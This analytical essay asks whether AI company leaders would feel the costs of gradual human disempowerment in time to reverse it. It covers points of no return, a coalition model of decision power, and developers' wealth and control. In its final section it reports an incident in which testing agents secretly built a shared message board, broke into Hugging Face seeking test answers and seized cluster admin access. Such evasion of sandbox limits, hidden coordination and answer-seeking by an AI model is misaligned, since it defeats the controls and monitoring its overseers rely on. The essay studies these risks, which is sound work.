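# Would AI developers suffer from gradual disempowerment in time to stop it?

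## Gradual disempowerment and the argument that developers share everyone's fate

Gradual disempowerment is a hypothesised process in which people gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over human work and judgement. It could happen without a coup or an AI rebellion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, contrasting it with the abrupt AI takeovers that most writing on AI risk describes. They argue that the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible, which would make it an existential catastrophe, one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

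The more familiar worry is that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning their aims will differ from those of the people they should serve. Good aims would remove much of that worry but would not obviously prevent gradual disempowerment, because people could hand over control piece by piece to systems that do more or less what their owners ask.

The people who lead and own the companies building the most capable AI systems ("developers" for short) live in the same world as everyone else, so they have a selfish reason to prevent any catastrophe that would ruin them too. This is one reason for optimism about AI catastrophes in general. It is much less obvious that developers would act on it early enough in a slow catastrophe.

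### Why societies serve people, and why they might stop

Economies and governments have served people well over the long run, according to *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Populations have grown, incomes have risen and people live longer, even though these systems often do harm, such as by waging wars and polluting rivers. Kulveit and colleagues point to two kinds of cause to explain why these systems roughly serve human interests.

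The obvious reason companies and governments serve people is that people deliberately control them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The other reason, which nobody designed, is that these systems cannot run without people. A company that nobody will work for makes nothing, and a government that drives its population away loses its taxpayers and its army. So rulers and owners have had to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content, even where no vote compelled them to.

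In an interview for CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Kulveit compared a state that runs on AI to today's oil states, which he said tend to be authoritarian because they do not depend on most of their citizens for taxes. The analogy cannot establish what an AI-run state would do, but if anything it understates the worry. An oil state still needs people to police the streets and fight its wars, and a state with automated police and soldiers would need hardly any.

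A similar dependence on people has limited culture. Tom Davidson, who is mostly critical of Kulveit and colleagues, makes this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Cultures have so far had to keep their members alive and economically productive or lose out to their neighbours. Once machines do the work, a society could adopt ideas that are terrible for people and still produce as much as before.

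AI threatens both causes. It directly removes the need for human labour and thought, and it indirectly weakens deliberate control. For example, a minister who relies on AI systems to draft laws and explain their effects still signs them, and a voter can still vote the minister out, but neither may understand the machinery of government well enough to direct it.

Competition can push people into gradual disempowerment even when they would rather avoid it. CBS News gives the example of a hammer factory whose owner has known the workers and their families for years and does not want to dismiss them. When a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and for less money, the owner must automate or close, because most customers want the cheapest hammer and do not care who made it. The same choice recurs in every industry. Armies face it too, because a side that waits for human decisions would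 be slower than one that does not.

An OpenAI employee, speaking in a personal capacity in the lecture *The Silent Consensus*, stressed that gradual disempowerment does not require any owner to wish for it. Each decision to delegate a task or a judgement to an AI system can make sense on its own terms, but together these decisions could still lead people to give up effective authority over most of their civilisation.

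Kulveit and colleagues expect problems in one part of society to spread to others rather than be corrected by them. Governments might fail to protect human jobs, for example, because economic power shapes political decisions and how a culture sees itself. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to win governments and public opinion over to it. Meanwhile, people lose skills and organisations restructure around the machines, which makes their reliance on them hard to undo.

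This is a theoretical argument about societies that do not exist yet. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem could be very important but is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are. Davidson finds power concentration, where a few people keep control while most lose it, much more plausible than a process that disempowers everyone. The steps about competition and lost leverage seem to me firmer than the claim that the process runs to completion, because each of those steps has recognisable precedents and complete disempowerment has none.

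### Relative and absolute disempowerment

"Disempowerment" covers two conditions that feel entirely different to the people in them.

In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but their share of influence shrinks. A retired couple, for example, might live in a country where AI systems manage the companies, draft the legislation and produce most of the news. Their pension rises every year and their medical care is superb. They still vote and shop, but their votes and purchases no longer change much. The OpenAI employee compares people in this condition to a passenger in a very nice car who has no say in where it goes.

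In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer secure even basic needs or protections. For example, AI-run companies in the same country might outbid households and farmers for land, water and electricity until the couple could not afford to eat or heat their home. The couple might appeal to a court and then to a ministry, but no institution would have both the power and a reason to help them.

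People in the first condition might be unable to leave it when it starts to turn into the second. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to civilisational catastrophe, raises the possibility that people remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing meaningful influence. The couple's comfort is therefore no evidence that they, or anybody else, could regain control.

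Some people don't see relative disempowerment as a loss. 80,000 Hours says some versions could look like a utopia under benevolent AI management, and Davidson thinks that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Because relative disempowerment can be pleasant, developers may have less incentive to stop it.

### The shared-fate argument

The shared-fate argument is that developers will avoid a catastrophe because they would suffer it themselves. A good statement of it appeared in a May 2025 dispute on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good using evidence and reasoning. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, had described a coordination problem in which everyone might privately agree that racing towards AI that matches the smartest humans is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead.

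Matthew Barnett replied beneath the essay that this misdescribes the situation. He drew on a model by the economist Chad Jones in which the same actors enjoy the benefits of faster AI and face the danger of extinction from it. As Barnett presents the model, a faster pace of research adds to the growth of consumption and also to a one-time probability that everyone dies. The best policy is to speed up until a further increment of growth is worth no more than the further increment of risk it brings, and to stop there. (Jones treats the choice as whether to stop rather than how fast to go; Barnett thinks the difference unimportant for his purpose.)

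A factory that dumps waste into a river has little reason to weigh the harm, because it falls on people downstream. Barnett argues that AI developers are in a different position. A system that destroys the world would kill its engineers, investors and founders, who live in the "blast radius" like everyone else, and wipe out the billions of dollars that developers hold in company shares. He adds that the main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, also spread far beyond the company that develops the technology first. Developers therefore share much of the risk and much of the benefit, so a company weighing its own interests already takes into account a large part of society's. Barnett suggests that companies appear to be racing mainly because people disagree about how large the risk is and how much growth is worth.

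In another online exchange, about whether AI executives are accountable to anyone, one participant made the same case with a story about a king. The king is tired of seeing his subjects die of disease and wants to try a new vaccine on all of them. Critics warn that the injections will kill people. But the king takes the same vaccine as his subjects, so if he got the chemistry wrong, he dies too. The participant thought this was a far stronger safeguard than any promise by the king to debate his critics.

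The argument is attractive because it doesn't require developers to be kind or public-spirited. They only have to want themselves and their families to live and their fortunes to keep their value. Pointing out that executives are greedy is therefore no objection, because the argument relies on their greed. It also doesn't depend on outsiders catching a company in time, since developers see how their own systems behave before regulators do and can order a halt themselves.

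It does depend on two things: the harm has to reach developers, and they have to believe in it while they can still act. Barnett's own explanation of the apparent race leaves the second of these exposed, since a developer who underestimates the risk will sincerely choose too fast a pace. (Critics also dispute whether the shared stake survives competition, given that a company which holds back alone still faces the risks its rivals create.)

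### Why the argument fits extinction better than slow change

The argument that developers share everyone's fate fits sudden extinction almost perfectly. Developers would lose everything on the same day as everyone else, and no amount of money could save them. They would have to act on foresight alone, because nobody would feel the loss in time to learn from it. But they would have a single stark event to foresee, and no developer could imagine coming out ahead.

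Slow change affects people at different times. In the sequence 80,000 Hours sketches, a financial firm adopts AI traders that beat human ones, and politicians adopt AI advisers who help them win elections. These early adopters "experience success" rather than disempowerment, and their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price falls. Officials discover that they don't understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. Signs that the whole arrangement is drifting away from human interests might appear only after that.

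Because developers sell the AI systems, they gain revenue, and presumably influence, at every stage of gradual disempowerment in which others lose a little influence. They would be among the last to suffer, and for a long time they would benefit from the process that might eventually ruin them.

The king's critic in the online exchange saw the same weakness. A medicine that kills everyone within a week will not spread far. But if it kills people ten years later, and a neighbouring country offers the king a very good financial deal for accepting it, he could quite easily persuade himself that the medicine is fine. He would still take the same injection as his subjects and share their fate, but the delay and the money would remove most of his incentive to reject it.

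Slow loss is also hard to notice. In the Homeland Security Newswire interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, a policy research organisation, said, "It could feel like a convenience, a relief." He and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled several ways in which AI could erode human agency. The subtlest is agenda control, where people still make the final choice but an AI system has selected the options, so nobody misses the ones it left out. Their model establishes that people could lose control this way, but it doesn't establish how often they would. Still, an executive who chooses among excellent AI-written proposals all day has no particular reason to feel less powerful than before.

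Davidson argues instead that slowness helps, because it gives people time to understand the problem and respond. He adds that if everyone ended up absolutely disempowered, all humans would have an extremely large incentive to solve the problem. He seems right about the size of the incentive, but it helps only if people can still act on it. The couple who cannot get a hearing from any court have a very strong incentive but cannot act on it.

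### The two dates

The dispute therefore depends on which of two dates comes first. One is the point of no return, the last date on which a specified group, using specified means, could start to reclaim control with a reasonable chance of success. The other is the date on which developers first suffer a serious personal loss, meaning a loss of wealth, control, standing, liberty, safety or life large enough to change what they do.

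*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment as a state in which people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of restoring it. A decline in influence therefore doesn't by itself mark the first date, because people could have very little influence and still be able to win it back.

Suppose, for illustration, that voters and legislators could start to reclaim control no later than 2035, and that no developer loses anything serious before 2040. The developers' losses would then come at least five years too late to help. If their losses begin in 2030 instead, they have five years to change course, and the shared-fate argument may work for slow change, provided that five years is enough. If a few owners keep control throughout, developers may never suffer a serious loss, in which case they would not share everyone else's fate.

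The order of the dates settles only whether developers could act in time if they waited until they felt the loss. A developer in 2030 might foresee a loss coming in 2040 and act on that expectation, much as the shared-fate argument supposes people would act on the prospect of extinction.

Both dates depend on how much human work AI can replace, and by late 2026 it could already replace a great deal. In November the evaluation group METR published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models could complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and the length of feasible tasks was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed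 evaluation useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

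## What a point of no return is and whether anyone could recognise it

The point of no return is the harder of the two dates to identify, because nothing visible has to happen on it. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defines it as the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He wrote the essay partly with career plans in mind. Someone who expects AI systems to seize power in 2040 might plan to spend ten years on training first, but that plan wouldn't help if nobody could change the outcome after 2032.

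Kokotajlo gives three examples of how the point of no return could pass while people still run the world. In the first, a company has built a superhuman AI system and kept it contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and rivals will soon build and release their own. Those systems might need years to conquer anything, but there is too little time left to convince the rivals of the danger. In the second, much weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are so profitable that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down or keep AI out of positions of power. In the third, AI is good at little except persuasion, but persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that no warning can convince governments or AI companies.

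The example in which weak AI systems spread through the economy is the closest to gradual disempowerment. It doesn't require superhuman AI, and the people in it wish they had built a political movement earlier, when they would have met less opposition.

Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with much the same idea. Ord advises people to "focus on the time of action", when they can still do something, rather than on when the catastrophe arrives. He mentions climate change, where the effects come so late that people could pass the point of no return well before they feel them. If Ord is right, the day a developer first loses something serious is worth watching only if it falls within the time of action.

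### Too late for whom, and by what means?

One reader of Kokotajlo's essay objected that no such day exists independently of what people can do about the problem. The reader gave the example of a one-kilogram ball dropped from a very tall tower, which gains about 9.8 metres per second of speed every second. Asking when it becomes too late to stop the ball makes no sense until someone names a way of stopping it. A net that can absorb 49 units of momentum (kilograms times metres per second) will catch the ball during the first five seconds and tear after that. A net twice as strong will work for ten seconds. Since the moment when it is too late depends on the net, nobody could use that moment to decide how strong a net to buy.

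Kokotajlo agreed, and pointed out that his definition already refers to a particular "we" with a certain amount of influence. The reader also questioned whether the loss of influence can ever be dated to a single day. In the reader's view, people lost a little influence when OpenAI launched, and a little in 1960 when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not give up his other work to work on alignment. Kokotajlo replied that he measures the loss against the influence people have now, so the point of no return comes when most of that is gone. His essay also allows that influence might fade over several years, and may already have begun to. A "date" is therefore shorthand for a period of time, perhaps a long one.

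The idea is still useful, but the objection shows that a proper definition has to specify a group *G*, a set of means *M*, a limit *C* on what the group will give up, and the lowest chance of success *p* that the group considers worth the attempt. The point of no return is the latest date on which *G* could start using *M* and have a probability of at least *p* of reclaiming control without giving up more than *C*.

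Suppose a parliament wants to take the tax system back from AI, and its chance of success is 80% if it starts in 2030, 50% if it starts in 2033, and 20% if it starts in 2036. It has to start by 2033 if it insists on at least a 50% chance, but can wait until 2036 if it would accept 20%. These numbers are invented, and real chances need not fall so steadily. They could rise for a while if people learn to control AI faster than they lose the power to do it.

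The point of no return may come later for developers than for the public. For example, voters might lose control of AI policy in 2031 while the head of an AI company could still order a halt in 2034. But a halt at one company may not restore anybody's control, because its competitors would carry on, and so would any customers who had copies of its models.

### Impossible, too costly or unwanted

An online essay on AI policy distinguishes a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from switching them off, from a soft one, when people could switch them off but no longer want to. They might refuse because the economy or the army relies on the systems, or because they have fallen in love with them. People have already grown attached to an AI model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, but users liked the older model so much that the company brought it back for paying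 customers. According to the essay, the soft point is about as irrecoverable as the hard one and likely to come first.

People might also want to turn back, and physically be able to, but find the price too high. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for this case. Before the threshold, institutions can still find the resources to rebuild human expertise through their normal processes. Beyond it, rebuilding would take such large and sustained investment that no institution could justify it while AI systems do the same work better. The threshold moves with the speed of AI progress, with how deeply institutions have delegated, and with where in those institutions people have lost their skills. The paper leaves its location for any major system as an open question. (Some mathematical models of skill loss contain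 a comparable boundary, between starting points from which skills recover and those from which they don't.)

Costs of this kind rarely rule out recovery altogether. A hospital that cannot justify training surgeons while robots operate more cheaply would probably find the money if the robots started killing patients. The threshold therefore depends on the institution's budget and on whether there is an emergency. But an emergency could move it only while somebody can still teach surgery. After that, no amount of money would bring the skill back quickly, and recovery would be much closer to impossible.

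Missing political will looks like the weakest candidate for a point of no return, because will can come back. A reader of the essay on hard and soft points made this objection, imagining that AI wrecks the job market and voters then elect parties that promise to stop it. The author replied that the soft point is more than a lack of interest today. It comes when AI interests have captured so much that no independent will to govern remains.

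That reply seems right, though it makes the soft point much harder to reach. A lack of will is final if the process has destroyed what produces will, such as a press that people trust or elections that change policy. Will can also return too late, after the other means of reversing course are gone. For example, voters might turn against AI in 2033 but have to wait until 2036 for an election, by which time nobody remembers how to run the ministries without it. If most people oppose a ban on AI in a country with free newspapers and an election next year, the ban is unpopular but still possible.

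### Why a slow reversal brings the deadline forward

Taking back control would take time, and the longer it takes, the earlier it has to start. Suppose a country's electricity grid runs on AI, and the last engineers who can run it by hand will retire in 2040. They have to train their successors before they go. If parliament needs two years to pass a law and the training takes six, the country has to start by 2032. If the grid operator must also spend three years replacing its control software before training can begin, the deadline moves to 2029.

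If people must regain control by date *D* and the reversal takes *L* years, they can start no later than *D* − *L*. For a loss to prompt developers to act in time, it has to come earlier still, because they would need time to notice it, trace it to the spread of AI and agree on what to do.

The reversal may also take longer the later it starts. Suppose rebuilding would take five years if it began at the start of 2027, and each year of delay adds half a year because more experts have left. A country that has to finish by the start of 2040 must begin by about spring 2032. If rebuilding always took five years, the country could wait until the start of 2035.

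Governments can act faster than this, but doing so can mean bypassing their normal processes. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had. Those who believed that AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's traditional processes. This is an awkward remedy for gradual disempowerment, because those processes are part of what people would be trying to keep.

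### Could anyone tell that the point was near?

Nobody can directly observe that a point of no return has passed, because that depends on what would happen if people tried to turn back. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, even a high estimated probability that people will lose their influence for good does not show that they already have.

Economic statistics may be a poor guide to whether a point of no return has passed. Kokotajlo warns that it could come years before milestones such as a doubling of world output within four years. European colonial expansion is a rough parallel. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. Somebody who watched only the growth rate would have missed one of the largest shifts of power in history. But most of the conquered territories eventually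 became independent, so an observer in 1700 would have been wrong to call their loss of control permanent.

It is also unclear who would notice a point of no return. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity as having no central authority, no explicit objectives and no designed system for correcting its course. For humanity as a whole, control means the collective capacity to set and reset goals. The paper adds that humanity has been resilient because its many parts tended to fail in different ways. If most ministries, banks and newspapers came to rely on the same few AI models, they might share the same blind spots, including about their own loss of control.

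*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that military officers might not detect subtle losses of control until they have already ceded authority. Kulveit and colleagues list the search for thresholds as a research priority, which suggests that nobody has found them yet. The military paper proposes that researchers who follow the same institutions over many years might be able to infer disempowerment before the worst effects arrive.

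Some apparent signs of control could be misleading. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* raises the concern that an institution gains legitimacy by visibly considering objections to AI decisions through formal channels, and may use that legitimacy to delegate even more to AI. This mechanism is plausible, but it doesn't mean that every appeals process is a false sign of control. An office that overturns 300 AI decisions a year and changes the system afterwards is exercising control, but one that receives 30,000 complaints and overturns no decisions is not.

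### RAND's model of who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) take a more systematic approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions, and is built on decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle an outcome by agreeing, whatever anyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. *Impossibility in Belief Merging* (2016), which deals with a related setting, calls a decisive coalition with one member a dictator.

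Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. Suppose five people decide by majority vote which hospitals a country builds. Any three who agree can settle the matter, so there are ten minimal coalitions of three people, and each person belongs to six.

In the model, AI could reduce these people's power in three ways. One is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the country uses automation to eliminate two of the five seats, any two of the remaining three people form a majority. There are then only three minimal coalitions, and the two people who lost their seats belong to none of them.

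Another is AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the deciding group. If they take two of the five seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members, but only one consists entirely of people. Those three people can still outvote the AI systems if they all agree. If AI takes a third seat, people can no longer form a majority on their own, and the three AI systems can decide without any human vote.

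The remaining way is agenda control, in which all five people keep their votes but an AI system chooses which proposals reach them. A change now needs the AI system to list it and three people to vote for it. If the AI system counts as a member, every minimal coalition for change consists of the AI and three people. The people can still limit its power by rejecting what it lists. But unless the committee's rules let them add their own proposals, they cannot approve any that it leaves out, including one to replace it.

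| Who decides | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Made up only of people | Made up only of AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Three people, two seats abolished | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Two people and three AI systems | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Five people, with AI choosing the proposals (for approving a change) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

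The committee shows why one number would not be enough. When AI systems take seats, the number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same, and only their membership changes. Counting every decisive coalition, minimal or not, would be worse, because the count would be the same under majority rule as it would be if one member decided everything. In either case, 16 of the 32 possible subsets of the original five members are decisive.

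Moon and Boudreaux also identify a terminal state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. They suggest monitoring how far a society is from it. (They go on to recommend policies based on the metrics, including minimum levels of human participation.)

### Why the terminal state is not the deadline

The last chance to act could come long before the terminal state, where the erosion ends. Once AI systems hold three seats on the hospital committee, people can no longer vote them out without an AI system's support. The committee is still far from the terminal state, because ten different coalitions can decide and nine of them include at least one person. Someone who measured only that distance would think there was still plenty of room to act.

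An analyst could also make the opposite mistake and treat a reversible loss of control as final. One AI system might decide everything in the committee while parliament can still abolish the committee with an ordinary vote. Whether the loss is final depends on institutions outside the group the model describes, so an analyst has to decide which institutions to include before the metrics mean much.

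The mathematics alone also does not make the terminal state permanent. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover from it. The AI systems would have to decide to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to take over, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Only the first reason follows from who holds the votes. The other two depend on skills and money, which a list of coalitions does not include.

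The terminal state also doesn't depend on whether the winners are human. If the founder of one AI company personally decided everything, society would have reached that state, and the founder would have lost nothing.

Boudreaux wants to track how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks an AI system handles. These are sensible things to measure, but the trends are ambiguous on their own. If doctors used to override a diagnostic system in 20% of cases and now do so in 1%, they may have stopped thinking for themselves, or the system may have improved. A hospital could find out by planting errors in a test set of recommendations and counting how many the doctors catch. Similarly, an agency could test its ability to turn back by running its payroll without AI for a week, which would tell it more than any survey of its staff.

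### Can people respond to problems as they appear?

People may not need to find the point of no return in advance if Davidson is right that slow change gives them time to respond. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he contrasts gradual disempowerment with AI takeovers and AI-assisted coups, where people may notice the danger only when it is too late, and where powerful opponents will resist any response. People could also use powerful AI to help with a gradual problem, provided it is not severely misaligned. He concludes that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

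This is a good argument against detailed planning now. A law written in 2026 to protect human judgement in banks might protect the wrong judgements, and legislators in 2030 will know far more. But it holds only if people keep the means to respond while they learn. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI platform Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill lose it, so when something goes wrong there may be nobody who can fix it, and they must hope that the AI systems can fix themselves. Davidson's AI helpers might well do the repairs, but people would then be relying on AI when they have reason to question it.

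Even people who see a problem clearly may fail to act together. Davidson describes how this could happen in a world with about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Suppose two countries want to slow down together, and each wants proof that the other's AI will keep the agreement. One country's AI would have to inspect the other AI's training data and code. The other country refuses, because the inspecting AI might leak its secrets and nobody has verified that AI either. A critic commenting on the essay added that people who cooperate must still bargain over how to divide the gains, and no split is obviously correct. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected, though he still thinks power will probably be concentrated in fewer hands, which would make agreement easier.

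Davidson also expects leaders to have truthful AI advisers who warn them. Another critic asked why political leaders so regularly choose bad advisers today. He replied that advisers seem more likely to warn too little about relative disempowerment, or about a future much worse than it could have been, than about everyone dying. This is a substantial concession about timing, because people could pass the point of no return during relative disempowerment, while they are still comfortable.

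Formal titles could hide the loss as well. A defender of the theory pointed out that the British state still does many things in the name of a king who has very little say in them. Another participant replied that the British kings' loss of power was not subtle and that they noticed it. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to him. The history partly supports both participants. Titles did outlast power, but the people losing power could usually tell, and their opponents often had to use force.

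Even if Davidson is right that people will learn from gradual change as it unfolds, some of the work cannot wait. A government that wants to know in 2032 whether its officials overrule AI advice less often than in 2026 will need a count from 2026, so it has to start counting now.

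## What AI company leaders stand to lose, and which losses have already reached them

In 2026, Florida sued OpenAI's chief executive personally, a man threw a firebomb at his house, and OpenAI's own AI agents broke into its research computers. If AI developers are already suffering losses, self-interest may move them to act before the late stages of gradual disempowerment, though this depends largely on what they lost and why.

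A serious personal loss has to be large enough to change what a developer does, so whether a sum is serious depends on the person's wealth. Somebody with $20 billion can lose $1 billion and carry on as before, but a $5 million fine would probably change the behaviour of a manager who has $6 million.

The table gives a rough judgement of when developers would suffer each kind of loss from gradual disempowerment. "Early" means while voters and governments could still take back control, and "late" means after that.

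| What a developer could lose | When | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Late or never | Owners profit as AI replaces workers |
| Control of the company | Late or never | Voting rights can outlast real influence |
| Reputation | Early | People who lose work or pay more for electricity may blame AI companies |
| Legal protection | Rarely | Selling a product that customers prefer is legal |
| Physical safety | Early for a few, late for most | Angry individuals can attack long before police protection fails |
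| Influence over their own AI systems | Early, but easy to miss | AI companies hand their own work to AI sooner than most |
| Life | Late or never | People die only if the process goes as far as absolute disempowerment |

Developers can also lose any of these for unrelated reasons, such as a stock market crash or a quarrel in the boardroom.

### A company can lose money while its founders get rich

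Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion the quarter before. Over the same period it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to the securities filing described in The Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Customers wanted more computing power than the company had, so it bought $5 billion worth at short notice and high prices. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) adds that a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations contributed to the loss.

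Anthropic's founders did not become poorer. The company's shares were offered at $83 and closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading. Each of the seven founders sold 3,378,378 shares and kept roughly 240 million, according to The Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The sale brought each founder about $280 million before fees and tax. At the closing price, chief executive Dario Amodei's remaining shares were worth about $23 billion.

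If the share price then fell by 90%, Amodei would still have about $2.3 billion in shares, as well as the cash. Mint's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut* reports that all seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropy, so charities would bear most of the loss. If Amodei gave away his 80% after the crash, he would keep about $460 million in shares. He might care a great deal about the charities, but his own comfort would not be at risk.

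OpenAI loses far more money. In the third quarter it had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of about $10 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). It was on track to burn $45 billion in cash over the year, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026).

OpenAI's two most senior leaders stand to lose very different amounts. Forbes estimates that Greg Brockman, the president, has a fortune of about $25.5 billion, nearly all of it from a stake of just under 3% in OpenAI. It estimates that Sam Altman, the chief executive, who owns no shares directly, has about $3.3 billion (both figures are reported in Huxiu's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026)). Altman's money comes largely from outside investments such as Reddit and the fusion company Helion, and his OpenAI salary is around $76,000,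 according to NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?*.

If OpenAI's shares became worthless, Brockman would lose almost everything, while Altman would lose little directly, though his other investments might fall too. When asked what would happen if the share price dropped, Altman said "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). Barnett's point that developers have billions in company shares at stake therefore applies well to Brockman but poorly to Altman, who runs the company.

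### Who could remove them?

Anthropic's founders jointly own Founder LLC, whose single special share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. According to The Financial Express, each founder has one vote on how to use that share. If a simple majority decides, four of them can decide an ordinary shareholder vote at a company worth more than $1 trillion. But a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can elect and remove a majority of the board, so the founders could still lose control of management.

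Altman has less protection. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company and held interests in it worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, also asked a court to remove Altman and Brockman and award $150 billion in damages, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses $38 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026) reports. The jury found that Musk had sued too late.

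Resignations have hurt OpenAI more clearly than they have hurt its leaders. When someone leaves, the company can lose an expert while a remaining leader gets a larger job. Only three of OpenAI's 11 co-founders remain, and several executives have left, but Brockman now runs both computing infrastructure and products, and Huxiu describes power gathering around him.

None of these threats to control came from the spread of AI through society. Musk's complaint was about OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Gradual disempowerment could leave every share and board seat where it is, while the people who hold them come to decide less and less. (Whether owners would eventually lose their power altogether is a separate question.)

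### OpenAI's agents inside its own computers

The July 2026 incident came much closer to a loss of control over AI itself. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and had set up the tests to keep the agents from reaching the internet or one another. But the agents used an internal software service as a message board to share what they had learned, and they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test questions. By 19 July they had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

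The warning signs were weeks old by then. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message on a message board on 12 May, and one internal team saw some of this activity later that month. The agents used the service so heavily that it failed on 4 July. Security staff repaired it and wiped the board, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know the board existed. Testing resumed, and the agents had rebuilt the board by 8 July. Staff uncovered what was going on only after a security alert on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

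This is mostly OpenAI's own account. OpenAI asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), so they did not cover the break-in on 19 July. But OpenAI had little reason to invent such an embarrassing episode.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company describes the result as "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, said it would slow model development.

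So a developer can respond quickly to a loss it has already suffered. But in this case the company bore most of the loss. No published figures show that Altman or Brockman lost money, and both kept their jobs.

### Lawsuits, unpopularity and violence

California sued over the incident on 16 November. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for people or organisations the state may add later. The suit names no executive. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading people about safety and creating a public nuisance, and cites more than 80 occasions when the company reported losing control of agents during testing. It wants court orders, the return of money or property, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety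 Failures*, 2026).

The fines in California's suit against OpenAI might be tiny compared with the company's revenue. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, about what OpenAI took in every three minutes in the third quarter. A court could count far more violations, and an order to change how OpenAI trains its models could cost much more than any fine. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

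In a complaint of 1 June, Florida sued Altman and five OpenAI entities for damages, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Florida Attorney General wants to hold Altman "personally liable" for allegedly reckless and wilful conduct. If Florida wins, his personal loss could be serious even for a billionaire. But the case is about harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, and a court could uphold every claim without considering whether people are losing influence over the economy.

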